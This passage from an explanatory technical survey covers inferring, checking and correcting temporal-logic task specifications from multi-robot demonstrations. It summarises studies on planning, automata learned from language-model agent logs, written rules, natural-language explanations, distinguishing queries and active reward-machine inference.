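The agents learn to carry out only single subtasks, which they practise in random combinations. At run time the planner assigns each agent its current subtask. Guo and colleagues tested teams of three that moved among coloured regions and sensed them with simulated lidar. The table shows success rates on specifications the teams had not seen. "Longer tasks" needed more subtasks than the tasks used to train ACC-MARL, the method of Yalcinkaya and colleagues.

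| Method and requirements | Tasks of ordinary length | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ACC-MARL, individual tasks only | 21% | 4% |
| SpecMAGIC, individual tasks only | 95% | 96% |
| SpecMAGIC, with dependencies | 94% | 84% |
| SpecMAGIC, with counts | 95% | 94% |
| SpecMAGIC, with both | 91% | 83% |

The comparison is hard on ACC-MARL, which assumes that every agent can see the whole environment. Here the agents had only their lidar.

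Guo and colleagues prove that every plan the planner returns satisfies all the formulas, and that if a plan exists, the chance of finding one approaches certainty as the search continues. The proof covers the sequence of subtasks but not how the robots carry them out. On the longer tasks with both kinds of team rule, the robots broke a requirement in 8% of runs and left the task unfinished in another 9%. The planner also has to direct every robot throughout the run, which may become a bottleneck for larger teams. It accepts ready-made automata in place of formulas, so it could in principle use automata inferred from joint demonstrations, but the researchers tested it only on specifications they had constructed.

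## How can an inferred specification be checked and corrected?

A planner can guarantee that a plan satisfies the formulas it is given, but if a program inferred the wrong formulas, the plan will carry out the wrong task. Replaying the recordings may not expose the error, because a wrong formula can accept every recording. Reading the formula may not expose it either, since people often misjudge what formulas allow. The designer usually needs information that the recordings don't contain.

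### Different tasks, same recordings

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* describes a fundamental limit of demonstrations. If two tasks call for nearly the same behaviour in the demonstrated world, no program can tell them apart without strong priors or other information. For example, if the demonstrated world has no lava, no number of recordings will provide evidence about whether the robot must avoid it.

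The parcel task has several gaps of this kind. A never goes near the store in runs 1 and 2 because it has no errand there, so the recordings would look the same whether or not A is allowed in the store. B has the parcel at moment 5 in run 1 and at moment 7 in run 2, so a deadline of moment 7 fits as well as no deadline.

A less obvious gap in the door rule is whether B may be in the doorway at the moment A first presses. The "until" version allows this, but the "release" version doesn't. Both recordings fit both versions, because B enters the doorway one moment after A's first press in run 1 and two moments after it in run 2.

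A new recording can distinguish two candidate specifications only if the demonstrators have a reason to behave differently under them. A competent team might never send A into the store, even if the task allowed it. But the designer can find out without a recording by asking the demonstrators whether a run in which A enters the store would satisfy the task.

Other candidates differ only on runs that can't happen in this building. "B gets the parcel" and "B goes through the doorway and then gets the parcel" agree on every run possible here, because the doorway is the only way into the store. The difference is harmless until the robots move to a building where the store has a second entrance. To find such differences, the designer has to consider other buildings or record the robots in one.

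### Describing behaviour without judging it

An inferred automaton may also describe what agents do without stating what they should do. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build automata from the logs of language-model agents that repair software, browse the web or serve customers. Their program works in three steps:

1. It turns each message in a log into one of a small number of activities, such as "search" or "edit", often by taking the name of the tool that the agent used.
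2. It arranges the sequences of activities in a tree and merges all the states that the same activity leads to. The automaton then has one state per activity and a start state, and its transitions show which activities have directly followed which.
3. It deletes any transition that occurs only once in the logs, unless there is no other way out of that state.

On twelve public collections of logs, this produced automata with 7 to 43 states, each in about a tenth of a second or less. Cho and colleagues measure fit as the share of a run's steps that the automaton can replay. On runs not used to build the automata, the average fit was at least 0.997 in every collection. On the eight collections of real logs with usable success labels, the automata rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of real sequences with their steps shuffled, so they don't simply accept everything.

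But fit did not predict success. Cho and colleagues measured the chance that, judged by fit alone, a randomly chosen failed run looks worse than a randomly chosen successful one. It was about 0.5, no better than guessing, because the program treats failed runs the same as successful ones and every state of the automaton is accepting. One collection consists of 184 failed runs in which several agents delegated work to each other. The program built a nine-state automaton from most of these runs, and the automaton replayed the rest perfectly.

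Cho and colleagues built separate automata from successful and failed runs on a set of customer-service tasks, and the two had the same structure. On a set of coding tasks, they differed, with the successful runs using 9 of the 25 states and 16 transitions, and the failed runs using all 25 states and 60 transitions. However, about 84% of the coding runs failed, so there were over five times as many failures as successes in which rare transitions could appear.

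The structure also seems to depend more on the tools and tasks than on the agent. In the customer-service tests, automata built from one language model's logs could replay, on average, 96% to 99% of the steps in other models' logs.

Such an automaton can miss a rule even if every recording is a success. Suppose that in several recordings B waits in the hall, A presses the plate, B waits again, and B then goes through the door and gets the parcel. The program merges the two waits because they are the same activity, so the automaton also accepts a run in which B waits, goes through the door and gets the parcel without A ever pressing the plate. The automaton's state records only the last activity, but the door rule depends on an earlier one.

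Cho and colleagues needed labelled runs to predict failures. They trained a classifier on features such as how often a run visits each state and how unusual its transitions are. It scored between 0.70 and 0.94 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. A simpler monitor checked for coding agents stuck in loops. It achieved an F1 score of 0.90 after about a third of the run, but so many runs failed that flagging every run would have scored 0.91.

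The methods described earlier that compare demonstrators with random agents go further than this, because they assume the demonstrators are trying to achieve something. They can still infer a requirement from a shared habit or an accident of timing. The designer then has to correct the specification, and researchers have tried four ways of doing so.

### Adding a written rule

*Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2020) describes a method in which a person demonstrates a movement to a robot and then adds rules in LTL. In the main example, the person steers the robot's arm to pour from a cup, then adds the rule that it must not tip the cup until it is close to the bowl. A demonstrator with shaky hands may spill some of the liquid, and a robot that only copied the demonstration would repeat the mistake.

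A neural network learns the movement by minimising the sum of two penalties. The imitation penalty is the average squared distance from the demonstrated path. The rule penalty measures how far the formula is from being satisfied. If the robot must stay above a height of 0.25, the penalty at each moment is the amount by which it falls short. "Always" takes the largest penalty over all moments and "eventually" takes the smallest. The program uses smooth approximations of the largest and smallest values, so that training can reduce the penalty gradually. (The formula itself stays fixed, and only the movement changes.)

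If the approximations are close enough to exact, a penalty of zero means the rule holds for that starting situation. To make it hold in similar situations, a second program looks for small changes in the robot's and objects' positions that make the movement break the rule as badly as possible. The network then trains on these changed positions. This makes violations less likely but doesn't prove there are none.

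The designer also has to choose a weight for the rule penalty. Suppose the demonstrated path runs 0.2 below the permitted height and the program can raise the whole path by x. With a weight of η, the total penalty is

x² + η(0.2 − x),

for x up to 0.2. It is smallest at x = η/2. With a weight of 0.1, the program raises the path by only 0.05 and still breaks the rule by 0.15. The weight has to be at least 0.4 before the rule holds. A designer who joins a written rule to an inferred automaton with "and", or imposes it during learning as Watanabe and colleagues do, doesn't have this problem.

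Innes and Ramamoorthy tested four rules on simulated curves in two dimensions: keep away from an object, visit two points, stay within a band and stay under a speed limit. They report that the method could handle all four, and that adding rules also improved a real robot's performance. All the tests involved one robot at a time. The program never queries the person, so she has to notice what the demonstration lacks.

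### Adding an explanation

A designer who can't write formulas may still be able to explain the task in English. Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024) point out in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* that a recording without an explanation can fit many specifications. For example, if p is true at all three moments of a trace, the trace fits "always p", "eventually p" and "p at each of the first three moments".

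The tool Janaka takes recordings and one explanation per task. A language model (ChatGPT 4.0 in the tests) uses both to guess which propositions and operators matter and proposes several formulas, which Janaka scores by how well they fit the recordings. If none scores well enough, Janaka replaces randomly chosen parts of the best formulas with blanks, and a constraint solver fills in the blanks so that the result fits the recordings better.

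In one example, a designer supplied logs from an app and explained that a user who logs in always stays logged in until they log out or their session expires. The language model got the inner part of the formula about right but put "eventually" in front of it, where the explanation requires "always". Janaka repaired the formula so that whenever a user logs in, they must at every later moment be using the app, logging out or having their session expire.

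Gupta and colleagues consider the repaired formula a better match for both the logs and the explanation, but it isn't quite what the designer said. It treats a user who logs out and then does nothing as having broken the rule. If the logs contain no such user, the formula can score highly for fit despite this mistake.

Gupta and colleagues tried the tool on 17 case studies, and in 12 it produced better formulas than the language model alone. Giving the language model the recordings as well as the explanation improved its answers in 10 cases and made no difference in 3. A newer language model might need fewer repairs. The app example has only one user at a time, so it doesn't show how well people can explain coordination, such as which robot has to wait for which.

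### Asking about a run on which two formulas disagree

The program can also choose the question. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, have a program show a person individual runs and ask whether each is acceptable. The person never has to read a formula. The program proceeds as follows:

1. The person labels ten initial runs as acceptable or not.
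2. The program lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the labels, and takes one of the smallest as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival formula and searches for a run that one of the two accepts and the other rejects. If there is no such run, the formulas mean the same thing, and the program discards the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise the person labels that run, and the program deletes every formula that disagrees with her answer. At least one of the two formulas always goes.
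5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 until it can't distinguish any remaining formula from the hypothesis.

In the earlier example, two robots happened to arrive together in all five recordings, A at the plate and B at a charger. The table shows four formulas that fit those recordings, from smallest to largest, and three runs the program could ask about.

| Formula | A arrives, B never does | A is on the plate only at moment 3, B arrives at moment 5 | A arrives at moment 3 and stays, B arrives at moment 5 |
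|---|---|---|---|
| `eventually press_A` | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| `eventually (press_A and charge_B)` | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| `(eventually press_A) and (eventually charge_B)` | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| `(not press_A and not charge_B) until (press_A and charge_B)` | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Suppose the timing doesn't matter to the designer. The program starts with `eventually press_A` and shows her the run in which B never arrives. She rejects it, which eliminates that formula. The new hypothesis is that both robots must be in place at the same moment. To compare this with the next formula in the table, the program shows her the run in which A has already left when B arrives. She accepts this run, which leaves only the correct formula.

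If she had rejected it, the program would have needed to ask her about the run in which A stays and waits for B. Her answer would have shown whether the robots only have to be in place at the same time or must also arrive at the same time.

Two answers are enough to identify the right formula here, whereas the scoring method in an earlier section needed four extra recordings with staggered arrivals before it favoured that formula. An answer has more effect than a recording because the program treats the answer as certain, so one careless answer can permanently eliminate the correct formula.

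The runs in such questions are hypothetical, so the robots don't have to crash or force a door to produce them. The questions can also reveal mistakes in a rule that the designer wrote herself. If a question describes the run in which B steps into the doorway just as A steps onto the plate, she may realise that the door would still be locked when B reached it. Her rule with "until" accepts that run, so she would have to replace it with the stricter version.

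### How many questions does it take?

Roy and Huang tested their method on 36 formulas, using a simulated teacher that always gave correct labels. For 20 of these formulas, the program could submit any sequence of events for labeling. For the other 16, it could submit only runs that were possible in one of four simulated worlds, each with a single agent. When the program compared all the rival formulas, it found a correct formula in all 180 trials. It needed an average of 16.2 labels for arbitrary sequences and 12.5 in the simulated worlds, including the labels in the initial sample.

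Few labels are needed because each one can eliminate many formulas. For the largest targets, the program generated up to 5.1 million formulas. If every label halved the number of candidates, 23 labels would be enough to identify one. The average for these targets was 20.9, partly because many of the formulas mean the same thing.

In the simulated worlds, a specification counts as "correct" if it is correct for the runs possible there. In a taxi task, for example, the program couldn't distinguish "deliver the passenger" from "pick up the passenger and then deliver them", and it didn't need to.

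A version that used less computation compared the hypothesis with only three rivals in each round and stopped if none of them led to a question. Depending on how it chose the rivals, it succeeded in 64% to 100% of runs with arbitrary sequences and in 50% to 80% of runs in the simulated worlds. With arbitrary sequences, it did worst when it chose the rivals closest to the hypothesis, because many of these were the same formula written differently.

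Roy and Huang then checked the results of the less demanding version on random runs, as a designer might before trusting an inferred formula. With arbitrary sequences, 60 random tests exposed all 44 wrong results. In the simulated worlds, 60 tests exposed only 3 of 135, and 300 tests exposed 21, because an agent that moves at random seldom gets far enough into a task to reach the point where the formulas differ. The wrong formulas that went unnoticed misclassified at most an estimated 0.2% of random runs, but competent agents might produce those runs far more often.

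The program can also collect hints through plain-language questions. The first questions are general, such as "Is something required missing?" If the answer is yes, the next questions cover which event is missing and when it should happen. Using correct answers to the general questions to narrow the search reduced the average number of labels from 16.2 to 14.6 for arbitrary sequences and from 12.5 to 10.5 in the simulated worlds. Wrong answers reduced the success rate from 100% to 74% for arbitrary sequences and to 54% in the simulated worlds, because the program widened its search only if no formula in the narrowed set fitted the labels. When the program used hints only to decide which rival formulas to compare first, wrong hints didn't prevent it from finding the correct one.

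The method would not yet be practical for the whole parcel task. The designer's three rules joined by "and" have a size of 11 by Roy and Huang's count, and the largest target they tested had a size of 7. When they allowed formulas up to size 9, with only three propositions, one test generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. The designer could learn the rules one at a time by answering a narrower question about each run, such as whether anything went wrong in the corridor, but she would have to know that there is a rule about the corridor.

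Roy and Huang leave tests with human users and with mistaken labels to future work. People might find a run easier to judge than a formula, but a joint run of ten robots is hard to follow.

### Asking how the expert would continue

A program can also query how the expert acts instead of asking the expert for a judgment. The program in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers a reward machine for one agent without being given any rewards or propositions. It has only a model of how the environment responds to actions and information about how the agent acts after different histories.

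The main evidence is a pair of histories that end in the same state but lead to different behaviour. Run 2 of the parcel task contains such a pair if we treat the two robots as a single agent, because they are in the same positions at moments 3 and 5 but act differently. The positions alone don't give a copying program enough information to choose the right action. Shehab and colleagues' program infers from the difference that the reward machine must be in a different state at each of those moments. A solver looks for a machine and a way of grouping positions into events that together separate all such pairs.

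Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S|u² are enough if the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u. When the true machine and the inferred one run side by side, there are at most |S| × u × u combinations of environment state and machine states. A longer history must repeat a combination, and the program can cut out the loop between the repeats without changing where the history ends. For the parcel task, with 36 joint positions and four machine states, the limit is 36 × 4² = 576 moments.

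Nobody could collect every possible history of that length. The active version of the program therefore requests extensions of particular trajectories a little at a time, which reduces the data needed and, indirectly, the computation. Shehab and colleagues demonstrate this in several single-agent grid worlds. For a team, all the experts would have to continue the run together, since each one's next action depends on the others.

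Several machines can lead to the same behaviour in a given environment, and the method aims only to find the smallest. An extension also shows only what the expert would do next, not whether something else would have been acceptable. If A always enters the corridor first out of habit, further extensions will keep showing A going first. If the program instead queries the designer about a run with B in front, the designer can say that it would count.
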